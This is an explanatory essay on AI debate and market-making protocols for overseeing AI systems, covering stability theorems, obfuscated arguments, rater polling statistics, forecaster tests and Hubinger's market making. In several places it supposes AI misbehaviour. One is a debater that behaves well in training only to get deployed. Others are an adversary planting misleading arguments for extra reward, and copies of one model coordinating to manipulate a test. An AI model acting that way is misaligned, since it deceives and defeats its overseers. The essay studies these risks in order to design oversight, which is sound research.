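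The corrected version uses *marginal* probabilities instead. A subclaim's marginal probability is its probability before anyone draws answers to the other subclaims. In the example, it is 50 percent for both subclaims, and a bet against it has an average payoff of zero.

The change also affects which arguments count as stable. Suppose three subclaims are true, but an estimator gives each up to a 10 percent chance of being false. If that limit applies to conditional probabilities, the subclaims cannot often be false together, and the probability that a majority are false is at most 2.8 percent. If it applies only to marginal probabilities, they may be false together more often, and that probability can reach 15 percent.

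The June 2025 definition could therefore require errors to shrink as they pass from subclaims to the claim they support. Its main theorem required an error of ε about each subclaim to cause an error of less than ε/2 about the claim. In their forum summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an estimator that assigns each subclaim a probability of 90 percent and should then assign the main claim 95 percent. No argument can meet this requirement under the marginal definition, because the estimator can always treat the subclaims it denies as failing together. The corrected theorem allows errors to grow, but the faster they grow, the smaller the honest prover's guaranteed reward.

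It also guarantees a larger reward for an argument of a given depth. The old rules set r to ε(1 − ρ)/4, with ρ below 1. For ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, r was 0.0125, and the guaranteed reward after five levels of decomposition was less than four trillionths. To keep the number of levels small, the old theorem allowed very wide decompositions. With ε = 0.1 and an argument as long as the square of the question's length, each claim would have thousands of subclaims, and the estimator's size grew exponentially with the number of subclaims.

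### Independent evidence

The June 2025 version also gave a general way to make arguments stable. Its Theorem 8.3 applied when every basic question put to the judge had many alternatives (s of them), each very likely to give the correct answer whatever the answers to the others were. The argument could then use the majority answer instead of relying on one judgement.

The estimator could introduce new errors at each level, so the construction made several copies of every part of the argument, each with fresh evidence, and took a vote at every level rather than only at the bottom. John von Neumann had used the same idea in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable components. The number of copies multiplies from level to level, and the proof needed more than three copies per level, so a five-level argument would need more than 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 independent pieces of evidence for each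 basic question.

The protocol had no way to check that the evidence was independent. The judge can say whether a paper supports an assumption, but these yes-or-no answers don't show whether several papers made the same mistake. Suppose three papers are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same dataset, the majority may be wrong 10 percent of the time, and adding a hundred more papers that use that dataset would not help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how a judge could establish independence. A later forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, tried to formalise the problem. Its author, who doesn't work on debate, presents it as an elaboration of the paper's open question.

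The July 2026 version does not include Theorem 8.3. Its new definition of stability does not use independence, since it already allows for subclaims that fail together. Anyone can calculate ρ from the combining rule and the prover's answers, whereas no one could establish independence from the judge's answers. Redundancy still helps, though less than before, because a vote can lower ρ towards 1 but not below it.

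Shared sources can also make the prover's rules for interpreting evidence fail. If the prover says that an assumption is justified whenever most papers support it, the argument depends on that rule being correct. When all the papers use the same flawed dataset, the rule can give the wrong answer even though the prover has reported every paper accurately. A low ρ shows only that the conclusion would withstand a few wrong answers, not that the rule is a reliable way to interpret the evidence.

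### Useful or safe?

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Soundness doesn't depend on it, so even when an argument is unstable, a suitable estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward near zero.

Without stability, however, an honest prover may also earn almost nothing. Suppose the designer sets ρ to 1.5 for a five-level debate, expecting three-way majorities, but the only arguments for the correct answer need all three subclaims at every level. An estimator that denies the answer and spreads its doubt consistently can limit the honest prover's reward to 1/243, or about 0.004, where a stable argument would have guaranteed 0.088. If η is also 0.004, the prover is not guaranteed to earn more by giving the right answer. Training on such questions would not reliably teach the prover to answer correctly, though it would not reward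 lying.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the designer can detect this failure from the prover's average reward. In the five-level example with η = 0.001, an average reward of 0.08 would mean that the prover answers at least 90 percent of questions correctly, while a reward of 0.004 would not support that conclusion. This inference holds only if the estimator has learned to respond well to the prover, since a weak estimator would also let a dishonest prover earn a high reward.

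The earlier way to achieve stability was voting, which replaced the original question with one about the majority of the evidence. The two questions had the same answer only if the evidence was independent, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that anyone who relied on voting needed independence for safety as well as usefulness.

The claim about safety also assumes that the judge is right. In the forum discussion, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Because the prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, it could steer the debate toward claims on which human ratings contradict each other. The estimator would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would examine every branch of the argument, and that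 systematic bias can make that full process unsafe, whatever shortcut the designer takes. He called this a big issue and said that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

### Barnes's objection

When the protocol appeared, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. In a 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. The protocol rewards neither kind, so it does not answer that question. Barnes also thought the paper's title, which mentions avoiding obfuscation, was a little misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the July 2026 version still has it.

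In one of the original examples, an honest debater says that a number is composite and supports this with a long proof that the primality test is reliable. The proof needs all its steps, so ρ is at least the number of steps at each level, and a hedging estimator can make the honest prover's reward negligible. Barnes read the June 2025 definition as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. Under the corrected definition, the prover may use such a proof, but the reward gap shrinks so quickly with depth that the practical difference is small.

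Barnes thought debate might still work if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for anything they know. Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in the human experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence. But Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned one of Christiano's, an AI system that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translated text. The system's reasons for preferring one translation may consist of many small pieces of evidence from across everything it has read.

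Alternatively, a better protocol might distinguish between debaters who could quickly tell where a flaw would be and those who could not. Someone who understands number theory can soon tell whether a proposed lemma in the primality proof holds, but nobody can tell by looking at an interval of large numbers whether it contains a factor. The two arguments may be equally long and fragile, but debaters understand the first much better, and the definition of stability doesn't account for this difference.

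Pfau thought the result should still be significant for most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, because unlike Barnes they had not seen them as only a completeness problem. Pfau agreed that researchers should find out how often stable arguments exist, and proposed test questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

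Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and wanted new experiments with human participants and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Irving thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes recommended using well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate and setting a demanding standard, such as reaching the right answer with very high reliability. Experiments that only try to beat a baseline need many debates, so each debate gets few resources and is shallow.

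When another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might have no stable argument, Barnes answered that stability trades off against compactness (how small the argument is), and that the important thing is how quickly a judge exploring the argument collects evidence about which debater is lying. Irving added that provability is just as important, because stability would be easy to obtain if provability weren't required. A standard technique in complexity theory rewrites a problem in terms of polynomials, whose value at one point can be recovered from their values at many others, so every answer would have plenty of backup. But the new subclaims would be about a polynomial's values at arbitrary points, and a prover that understood the original problem might not know them.

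Work by Li and colleagues from October 2026 limits what a better protocol could achieve. They consider a checker that sees the prover's entire tree of claims, has an honest opponent's help, and can ask the judge any of the questions at the bottom of the tree. They assume that these questions are all different and that the checker can learn the judge's answers only by asking. If each of the tree's d levels has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker must ask at least 0.8ρ<sup>d</sup> questions to be right 90 percent of the time. For five levels of three-way majorities with every claim true, that means at least 7 of the 243 questions. If every subclaim is necessary, the checker must ask at least 195.

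The proof finds a set of bottom questions that the checker is unlikely to ask and whose answers, if reversed, would reverse the conclusion. A checker that asks none of them cannot detect the change. Under these assumptions, no choice of rules can compensate for a fragile argument, because the number of questions the checker must ask depends on the argument itself.

Barnes's second hope also remains open because the assumption about asking may not hold for real debaters. In the model, the checker learns nothing about the next answer from the previous one, whereas a debater who understands number theory can judge a lemma without testing all its consequences. Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, or some knowledge of how human judgements depend on each other. Complexity theorists have made a lot of progress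 by looking inside the computation they were checking, but doing the same here would require something like the source code of human judgement.

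## What happens when estimates of 60 and 70 percent cannot be told apart?

A debate over probabilities needs some way of showing that a number is wrong. Suppose one debater gives a claim a 60 percent chance of being true and the other gives it 70 percent. They may have too few judgements to measure the difference, a problem that more raters would solve. They may also lack the computing power to sort claims that deserve 60 percent from claims that deserve 70, and more of it would help. Or there may be no fact that makes one number right and the other wrong, in which case neither more raters nor more computing power would help.

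### Too few judgements

In the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate, the disputed number is the share of raters who would answer yes. Suppose that share is either 60 or 70 percent, and the verifier polls n raters and puts the cut-off at about 65 percent. To mistake one share for the other only 5 percent of the time, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations from each. This requires

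n = (1.645 × (√0.24 + √0.21) / 0.1)² ≈ 243

so about 240 independent judgements are enough. With 20 judgements, a verifier that counts 13 or more yes answers as "70" mistakes 60 for 70 about 42 percent of the time and 70 for 60 about 23 percent of the time. Raising the bar to 14 only changes these errors to 25 and 39 percent.

The number of judgements needed grows quickly as the gap narrows, and telling 60 from 61 percent takes about 26,000. The judgements must also be independent. If every pair of raters' answers has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because the raters learned from the same guidelines, 240 answers carry only as much information as about 19 independent ones.

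The check that follows an abort in the published protocol is much stricter, because it has to catch lies far smaller than ten points. For K = 1, the tolerance of 1/(4D) is 1/600. An honest Alice may use up half of that, so the verifier's poll has to be accurate to within the remaining 1/1,200. The proof in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true value. According to this bound, a poll of N answers misses by s or more with probability below 2e<sup>−s²N/3</sup>. To bring that down to 2 percent, s²N/3 must equal ln 100, so

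N = 3 × ln 100 × 1,200² ≈ 19.9 million

The bound is a cautious one, and an ordinary normal approximation gives the same reliability with about 2 million answers.

A lie of ten percentage points is 60 times the tolerance, so a poll of that size would always expose it. With only 20 raters, a designer has to choose which debater to disadvantage. The table shows how often Alice wins after an abort if 70 percent of all raters would say yes.

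| Tolerance | Alice truthfully says 70 | Alice falsely says 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/600, as published | 19% | 11% |
| Just over 5 points | 53% | 34% |
| Just over 10 points | 78% | 57% |

With the published tolerance, Alice wins only if the poll matches her number exactly, which means 14 yes answers out of 20 if she is honest. Bob therefore wins most disputes whether or not she lied. Widening the tolerance lets Alice win more often when she is honest, but also when she lies.

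Even 240 raters would be too few for the theorem. They can support a tolerance of about five points, which corresponds to D = 5. Under the proof, small lies could then move the final probability by K/5. For K = 1 that is 20 points, more than the 16.7 points between two-thirds and one-half.

Prover-estimator debate cannot measure a probability by asking the judge the same question repeatedly, because the judge always gives the same answer. A single ruling of "true" is only 7/6 times as likely for a 70 percent claim as for a 60 percent claim. If the two estimates seemed equally likely beforehand, that ruling raises the chance that 70 is right from 50 to 54 percent. If an estimator says 60 about claims that are true 70 percent of the time, a prover that always answers "too low" gains 0.4 in seven debates out of ten and loses 0.6 in the other three. Its average gain is 0.1 per debate, which takes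 a few hundred debates to distinguish from luck.

### Claims that nobody can sort

Suppose there is plenty of data. Half the claims belong to a type that is true 60 percent of the time and half to a type that is true 70 percent of the time, but no feasible test can identify a claim's type. An estimator that says 65 percent for every claim is wrong about both types. A prover that calls the estimate too low gains 0.05 on average on one type and loses 0.05 on the other, so it gains nothing overall. It cannot do better by choosing which claims to challenge, because any selection rule it can compute picks both types equally often. The estimate of 65 percent satisfies the indistinguishability condition of Dwork and colleagues and survives every challenge.

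If the prover can guess a claim's type correctly 60 percent of the time, it earns an average of 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.01 per bet. The estimator can remove this gain without sorting the claims perfectly. It only has to estimate 66 percent for the claims that the prover assigns to the 70 percent type and 64 percent for the others, because those are the shares that are true.

This protection does not apply when the estimator is wrong about the average for a class of claims. If it assigns 60 percent to claims that come true 70 percent of the time, the prover can say "too low" every time and earn an average of 0.1 per bet without knowing anything about individual claims. Such an error is tolerable only if the class is rare.

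In the stochastic protocol, by contrast, an honest Alice can lose by giving the same estimate of 65. Suppose that for each question, either 60 or 70 percent of raters would say yes, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows that 65 is off by five points, and he doesn't have to say in which direction. He can simply abort, and a full-sized poll will show that Alice's number is outside the tolerance. The theorem excludes this situation by assuming that an honest debater can predict the judge's response to every question.

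### No right number

A reviewer might know that 60 percent of the functions a certain team writes work on the first try, and that 70 percent of functions of a certain length do. Both figures can be accurate, and a new function of that length from that team belongs to both groups, but it either works or it doesn't. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Frequencies exist only for groups, and a single case belongs to many groups with different frequencies.

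*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two worlds that no amount of data could tell apart, because their weather records look the same. In one, every day has a 50 percent chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is either 0 or 100 percent.

Two forecasters cannot keep disagreeing about many claims if they accept the same data. Roth and colleagues collect all the cases on which two models differ substantially in the same direction, and measure how often the event occurred. Suppose one model estimates 60 percent and the other 70 percent for each claim in a large group, and 66 percent of the claims turn out to be true. The first model's estimates are too low, so they raise them to 66 percent, which lowers its average squared error on the group by 0.06² = 0.0036. They then repeat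 the process with the next disagreement. Every correction reduces the error of at least one model, so the process must eventually end, leaving two models that nearly agree about nearly every case.

This takes little more data than measuring the frequency in a single group. If the disputed claims make up 5 percent of all claims, a random sample of about 4,800 resolved claims would contain the 240 disputed ones needed to tell 60 percent from 70. But Roth and colleagues guarantee only that the models will agree, not that their estimates will be correct. If nobody can sort the two types of claim, both models may settle on 65 percent for all of them.

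They also consider a man they call Kasey, whose case is among the last 1 percent on which the models still differ. They can say nothing about his true probability. Because such cases are rare, they suggest sending them to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours the person concerned. A debate designer could similarly reserve human effort for claims on which two estimators remain ten points apart.

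A remaining gap between estimates matters to the user only if it changes a decision. A team that merges code when it has at least a 65 percent chance of working would merge at 70 percent but not at 60, while a team that requires 90 percent would reject both. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that continues until the two models also recommend the same action for each case.

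### Why two forecasters are easier to test than one

Economists had already studied how to test forecasters when nobody knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. Later work showed that such a forecaster can pass any test that follows one forecaster's predictions over time and is sure to pass a real expert. A lone estimator's good record is therefore weak evidence that it knows anything about the process.

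A second forecaster changes the result. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, describe a test that groups occasions by what both forecasters said. In their example, one forecaster puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40 percent whenever the other puts it at 30. Unemployment cannot rise on both 40 and 30 percent of those occasions, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one of them fails. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, no matter what the others do. Alongside such an expert, an ignorant forecaster fails except when the true process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense.

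When both forecasters are ignorant, a stricter version of the test still stops them from both passing, except on a similarly small set of outcomes, but only if they randomise independently. Feinberg and Stewart point out that if the forecasters can coordinate their random choices, they can act as one forecaster and manipulate the test. Two copies of the same AI model might be able to coordinate in this way.

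Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a different test, in which they multiply together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred and choose the forecaster with the larger product. If one forecaster says 70 percent and the other 60, each true claim multiplies the ratio of the first forecaster's product to the second's by 7/6, and each false claim multiplies it by 3/4. If 70 of the first 100 claims are true, the first forecaster's product is nearly nine times as large. A tester who stops once one product is 19 times the other needs about 120 claims on average to reach the 5 percent error rate, half as many as with a fixed sample.

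However, this test always produces a winner, even when both forecasters are wrong. If 65 of 100 claims are true, the two products are almost equal and luck decides the winner. Both forecasters would fail Feinberg and Stewart's test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee holds only if one of the two is informed, and Feinberg and Stewart note that it gives no protection when neither is.

These tests do not carry over directly to prover-estimator debate. The prover says only whether an estimate is too high or too low, without giving a number of its own, and the judge rules on just one claim per debate, which the prover chooses. If the prover knows which claims are true and pursues only those, every 60 percent claim that reaches the judge will turn out true, even if only 60 percent of all such claims are true.

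Testing an estimator's ability to sort claims takes more data than testing its averages. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. This score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. On an equal mixture of claims that are true 60 and 70 percent of the time, an estimator that can sort them scores 0.225, and one that assigns 65 percent to all of them scores 0.2275. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference is entirely refinement. Choosing the better of the two with 95 percent reliability takes about 970 resolved claims.

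### Do people who say 60 and 70 mean different things?

In an intelligence textbook, Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) quote this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and test whether such fine distinctions contain information. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, rounded them to coarser scales, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened.

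One scale has seven equal ranges, and 60 and 70 percent both fall in the range from 57 to 71 percent. Rounding the forecasts in that range to its midpoint made the average score 2.3 percent worse. For *superforecasters*, the top 2 percent of performers in each year, the score was 7 percent worse. Differences within that range therefore carried some information, and they carried more for people who forecast well.

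Rounding forecasts to two ranges, "likely" and "unlikely", made scores 31 percent worse on average across the whole scale. Rounding to seven ranges made them only 1.9 percent worse. If debaters resemble these forecasters, probabilities would keep most of their advantage over verdicts even if nobody could tell 60 percent from 70. But rounding to seven ranges made the best forecasters' scores 40 percent worse on average, so precision may matter more for very capable debaters.

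The evidence has limits. The forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions an average of about eleven weeks before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts themselves instead of asking people to use a coarser scale. Every question had a public outcome, unlike most subclaims in a debate. But designers could test an AI estimator the same way, by rounding its numbers on questions with known answers. If its score doesn't worsen, the removed digits contained no information.

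### How ten points grow

A ten-point difference in the probability of each subclaim can become much larger in the conclusion. If an argument has ten independent steps that must all hold, the conclusion has a 0.6 percent chance of being true when each step has a 60 percent chance (0.6<sup>10</sup>). When each step has a 70 percent chance, the conclusion has a 2.8 percent chance, almost five times as high. If the conclusion instead depends on a majority of five independent subclaims, its probability is 68 percent with the lower estimate and 84 percent with the higher one. If each of those five subclaims itself depends on a majority of five others, the probabilities are 81 and 97 percent, and the conclusion is nearly six times as likely to be false with the lower estimate.

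Rounding early has a similar effect. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of someone assessing famine prevention in South Sudan who rounds a 12 percent risk down to 10 percent. Every figure they then calculate by multiplying by this risk is a sixth too low.

The figures for ten steps and five-way majorities assume independence, and whether that assumption holds can matter more than the difference between 60 and 70 percent. Without independence, the probability that most of five subclaims are true can be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent if each is 60 percent likely, and from 50 to 100 percent if each is 70 percent likely.

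In the stochastic protocol, the Lipschitz constant K limits how far the conclusion can move between the two estimates. For a five-way vote among independent raters, K is at most about 1.9, so a shift from 60 to 70 percent in each vote can change the result by at most 19 points, and the actual change is 15 points.

The stability condition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues compares each estimate with the correct answer, not with another estimate, so it gives no such limit. If a subclaim is true, an estimate of 70 percent has an error of 0.3 and an estimate of 60 percent has an error of 0.4. Under the condition, the conclusion's error is at most ρ times the largest error in the subclaim estimates. Once that product reaches 1, the condition no longer restricts the conclusion's error, since no probability can be off by more than 1.

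When a conclusion needs all three of its subclaims, ρ is 3. If all three are true and the estimator gives each 70 percent, the condition requires it to give the conclusion at least 10 percent. If it gives each 60 percent, ρ times the error of 0.4 is 1.2, which exceeds 1, so it may give the conclusion zero. For a large vote with two-thirds in favour, ρ is 4, and the condition stops constraining the conclusion once the estimates of the true subclaims fall to 75 percent, so estimates of 60 and 70 percent both leave the conclusion unconstrained.

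### What the estimator loses by saying 60

The estimator has only a weak incentive to choose 70 over 60 for a claim that the prover knows to be true. By the calculation in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' completeness proof, an error of e about the original question costs the estimator at least (r<sup>d</sup> − r<sup>d+1</sup>)e overall. In the debate about three tests of a pull request, where d = 1 and r = 2/3, lowering the estimate from 70 to 60 costs another

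0.1 × (2/3 − 4/9) ≈ 0.022

With five levels of decomposition, it costs 0.1 × ((2/3)<sup>5</sup> − (2/3)<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 0.0044.

Random draws can easily hide differences this small. If the estimator keeps its later estimates consistent with its opening one, the draws shift its reward by about 0.4 per debate with one level. Training would then have to average about 1,600 debates at each estimate to find that 70 percent is better, with a 5 percent risk of error, or about 20,000 with five levels. A designer could remove this noise by rewarding the estimator with the average over all possible draws instead of the result of one draw, since its stated distribution determines that average. Differences between questions would still add noise.

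The estimator can sometimes do better by reporting a probability it does not believe. Suppose 70 percent of a class of claims are true, the estimator cannot tell which, and the judge is about to rule on one. If the prover cannot tell either, it earns 0.1 on average against an estimate of 60 percent and nothing against 70, so the estimator should say 70. But a prover that knows every answer always bets in the right direction, gaining 1 − p on true claims and p on false ones when the estimator says p. It earns 0.46 on average against an estimate of 60 percent, 0.42 against 70 and 0.30 against 100, so the estimator should say 100.

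The estimator would therefore do best to state 100 percent for claims it considers 70 percent likely. This happens because the prover's rewards grow in proportion to the error, whereas the proper scoring rules that Barnes and Christiano used penalise large errors more than proportionally. The problem does not arise in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, where the estimator can learn what the prover knows. When the prover has private knowledge, an estimate of 100 percent may mean only that the estimator thinks the claim is more likely than not.

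### Who gains when the gap stays open

In the stochastic protocol, an undecided gap usually favours Alice, because her number is accepted unless Bob and the poll can show it is wrong. She can therefore choose whichever end of the undecided range helps her conclusion. Suppose that range is ten points wide at every step and the right answer is no. The program should output yes less than a third of the time, but Alice can raise that probability by up to 10K points. It stays below one-half only if K is below about 1.7, and K for the five-way vote may be higher than that.

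In prover-estimator debate, the estimator benefits when the prover cannot tell estimates of 60 and 70 percent apart. If the prover cannot tell whether 60 percent is too low, its best choice is to decline the bet, and the estimate stands without penalty. This protects the estimator against obfuscated arguments, but it also lowers the reward of an honest prover with an uncertain argument. In the debate about three tests, a prover with the right answer receives an average opening reward of 0.311 if the estimator says 70 percent and 0.267 if it says 60 percent. The prover can recover the difference only if it knows the subclaims well enough to win later bets.

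Market making rewards the debater that supplies the arguments for moving the predicted judgement. A judge with no firm reason to prefer 60 percent to 70 percent is easier to sway, so the protocol favours that debater.

A user who sees only the final estimate cannot tell whether anyone was able to check it. In the stochastic protocol, Bob's silence can mean that he agrees with Alice's number or that he cannot tell whether it is wrong. In prover-estimator debate, "about right" is just as ambiguous. Lewis recommends stating a precise number together with its *resilience*, which is how little one expects it to change with further evidence. An estimator could report 65 percent and add that more evidence might move it to 60 or 70, but neither protocol requires or rewards this.

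## What is an estimate measured against when the question never resolves?

A forecast of tomorrow's weather can soon be scored against the outcome. A forecast for 2060 can't be scored that way for decades, and a claim about a policy that nobody tried never can be. Because training can't wait for an outcome, each of the three designs compares the estimate with a standard that depends on human judgement and is available by the end of the debate.

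Some questions never resolve, such as whether a carbon tax that a parliament voted down in 2020 would have cut the country's emissions by at least 5 percent by 2025. Suppose a perfect model of the economy would put the chance at 60 percent. Nobody has such a model, so an honest debater would defend that number only by coincidence.

### Two numbers for a tax that never passed

In the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice forecasts the share of raters who would answer yes. Suppose 80 percent of them say yes because they think the tax would more likely than not have worked. Alice must defend 80 percent, whether those raters are nearly certain or barely lean that way. If every rater put the chance at 60 percent, they would all say yes and Alice would have to defend 100 percent.

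A designer could bring the two quantities closer by having the program draw a random threshold between 0 and 100 percent and ask a rater whether the chance is at least that high. A rater who believes the chance is 60 percent says yes to 60 percent of thresholds, so the overall rate of yes answers equals the raters' average belief. But an average of 60 percent lies between one-third and two-thirds, where the theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* doesn't guarantee either debater a win.

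In prover-estimator debate, every question has a fixed right answer, yes or no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as the answer that the full argument supports, given the judge's answers to the smallest questions it breaks down into. Suppose the prover argues that a tax would have cut emissions and makes three claims, any two of which are enough: similar taxes cut emissions abroad, drivers here respond to fuel prices as drivers there do, and factories would have stayed in the country. If the judge's answers support all three, the right answer is yes, and an estimator that had worked through the whole argument would give a probability of 100 percent, even though the tax had a 40 percent chance of failing.

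A lower estimate would express doubt about the argument's outcome. The rules test it against the estimator's own later numbers, and the judge rules only at the end. To learn about the chance itself, a user would have to ask a question such as "Was the chance at least 60 percent?", and the judge would have to be able to assess evidence about probabilities.

### How market making works

Market making uses the judge's own final belief. Hubinger's method in *AI safety via market making* (2020) trains one AI model, the predictor, to forecast this belief and another, the adversary, to write arguments that move the forecast. For a yes-or-no claim, training works as follows:

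1. The predictor reads the arguments so far and states a probability p<sub>t</sub>.
2. The adversary, which can put questions to the predictor, writes an argument intended to move the next prediction as far as possible from p<sub>t</sub>, in either direction.
3. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability p*.

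Training penalises the predictor in every round for missing p*. A standard penalty for this purpose is

−p* log p<sub>t</sub> − (1 − p*) log(1 − p<sub>t</sub>)

which is smallest when p<sub>t</sub> equals p*. The adversary's reward is the size of the change it causes, |p<sub>t+1</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>|. In the last round, p* can stand in for the missing next prediction. After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer questions.

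Suppose the predictor starts at 50 percent for the carbon tax. The adversary describes similar taxes abroad, the prediction rises to 75, and the adversary earns 0.25. The adversary then points out that those countries were also closing coal plants by law. The prediction falls to 65, and the adversary earns another 0.10. If no further argument changes the prediction and the judge also ends at 65, training penalises the predictor for its opening 50 and for the 75. Over many such questions, the predictor should learn to give the final number before it has seen any arguments.

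The name "market making" comes from a comparison with prediction markets. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs 40 cents, and a trader with $100 can influence the event. If the trader can raise its probability to 60 percent, $100 buys 250 shares, for an expected profit of $50. If the trader can lower the probability to 20 percent, $100 buys about 167 shares in the opposite outcome at 60 cents each, for an expected profit of about $33. A bigger change in either direction brings a bigger profit, so if such traders are present and the price still does not move, they have no way left to change the probability. Likewise, a stable prediction should be the belief the judge would reach after hearing every argument the adversary could make, including those it never actually wrote. Hubinger calls this belief a reflective equilibrium.

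The method also extends to open questions. The predictor then gives a probability distribution over the written answers that the judge might produce.

### What Hubinger expected to gain

In an ordinary debate, the judge weighs the best cases for two positions. In market making, the prediction has to withstand arguments for any position, so Hubinger expected it to come closer to what a person would conclude after considering everything.

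Cross-examination should discourage lying. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, and in the next round the adversary can question that copy and expose a lie. Once the predictor learns that exposed lies do not affect the judge's final belief, lying no longer changes the prediction, so the adversary gets no reward for it.

The adversary must be *myopic*, meaning it cares only about its reward in the current round. Otherwise it could make a misleading argument in one round to collect a second reward for refuting it in the next. An earlier proposal by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", had a similar weakness. It paid an informant whenever new information changed the buyer's mind, and Paul Christiano concluded that it would fail because the informant could split its information into ever smaller pieces.

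Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage. Debaters in ordinary debate also have to be short-sighted, because a system that plans beyond the current debate might behave well in training only to get deployed. But they are allowed to plan many moves ahead within a debate, so an overseer has to determine how far ahead they plan. In market making, an overseer only has to detect whether a model plans beyond a single step, which Hubinger expects to be much easier. The predictor would help with this oversight.

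### Would the prediction settle on the truth?

Readers of the post doubted that market making could handle arguments as large as debate can. If the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time, a debate can get down to a single number by halving the list ten times. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe the adversary's claim about the sum of either half, so the adversary would have to show about a thousand additions.

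Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor. The adversary might say that the list's total is 900 because the predictor gives 400 for the first half and 500 for the second, and the judge would check only that 400 and 500 make 900. If the predictor were right about the halves and wrong about the total, the adversary could gain by pointing this out. The same applies to each half and its own halves, down to single numbers, which the judge can read. The adversary therefore has nothing to gain only if the predictor is right about every part of the list.

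In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger extends this reasoning to prove that an optimal predictor could answer every question in EXP, the class of questions a computer can settle in exponential time. A reader objected that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on such problems, so an argument about optimal play may not apply to any real system. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a training method would produce at its optimum.

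Before the predictor is reliable, its mistakes can support each other. The adversary might argue that 8 − 5 = 2 because the predictor's output is 2 + 5 = 8, and later argue the reverse. Each step is valid, but both claims are false. Hubinger accepted that the judge must insist on support from smaller claims. One commenter expected correct answers to spread upwards from the simplest cases, because people would find arguments from those cases more convincing, but thought this less natural outside computation. It is hard to say whether a claim about drivers' habits is simpler than a claim about national emissions, and neither reduces to a number that the judge can read directly.

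The process may also never settle. In another commenter's example, the judge estimates how many of a very large number of coins came up heads. It counts the heads it has seen and assumes half the other coins are heads, so each coin the adversary reveals moves its estimate by half a head. A predictor that always gave the true total would leave the adversary with no reward. The adversary therefore does better by revealing coins unpredictably, which prevents the predictor from predicting the judge's final estimate.

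Hubinger answered that this adversary is not myopic in the intended sense, because it chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on how the predictor was trained. When the commenter asked how to train an adversary that ignores this effect, Hubinger suggested combining ordinary reinforcement learning, which at least does not push against myopia, with extra checks on the model, but said it was "still pretty unknown" whether that would work.

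Some questions take people too long to settle. A commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for more than three centuries without reaching a stable view. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge believes at that point. Hubinger intended training to continue until the prediction converges, but could not say what the predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any it was trained on. Many forecasts for 2060 are probably of this kind.

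Even a stable belief can be wrong. A commenter called Ofer pointed out that the adversary's first argument might both persuade the judge and make the judge ignore all later ones. The prediction would then stop changing, and the adversary would receive a large reward. Another reader gave the example of an argument that makes the judge run out of the room. Ofer added that ordinary debate seems to have the same problem. Hubinger also acknowledged that false arguments might be more convincing than true ones even after the judge has heard every reply.

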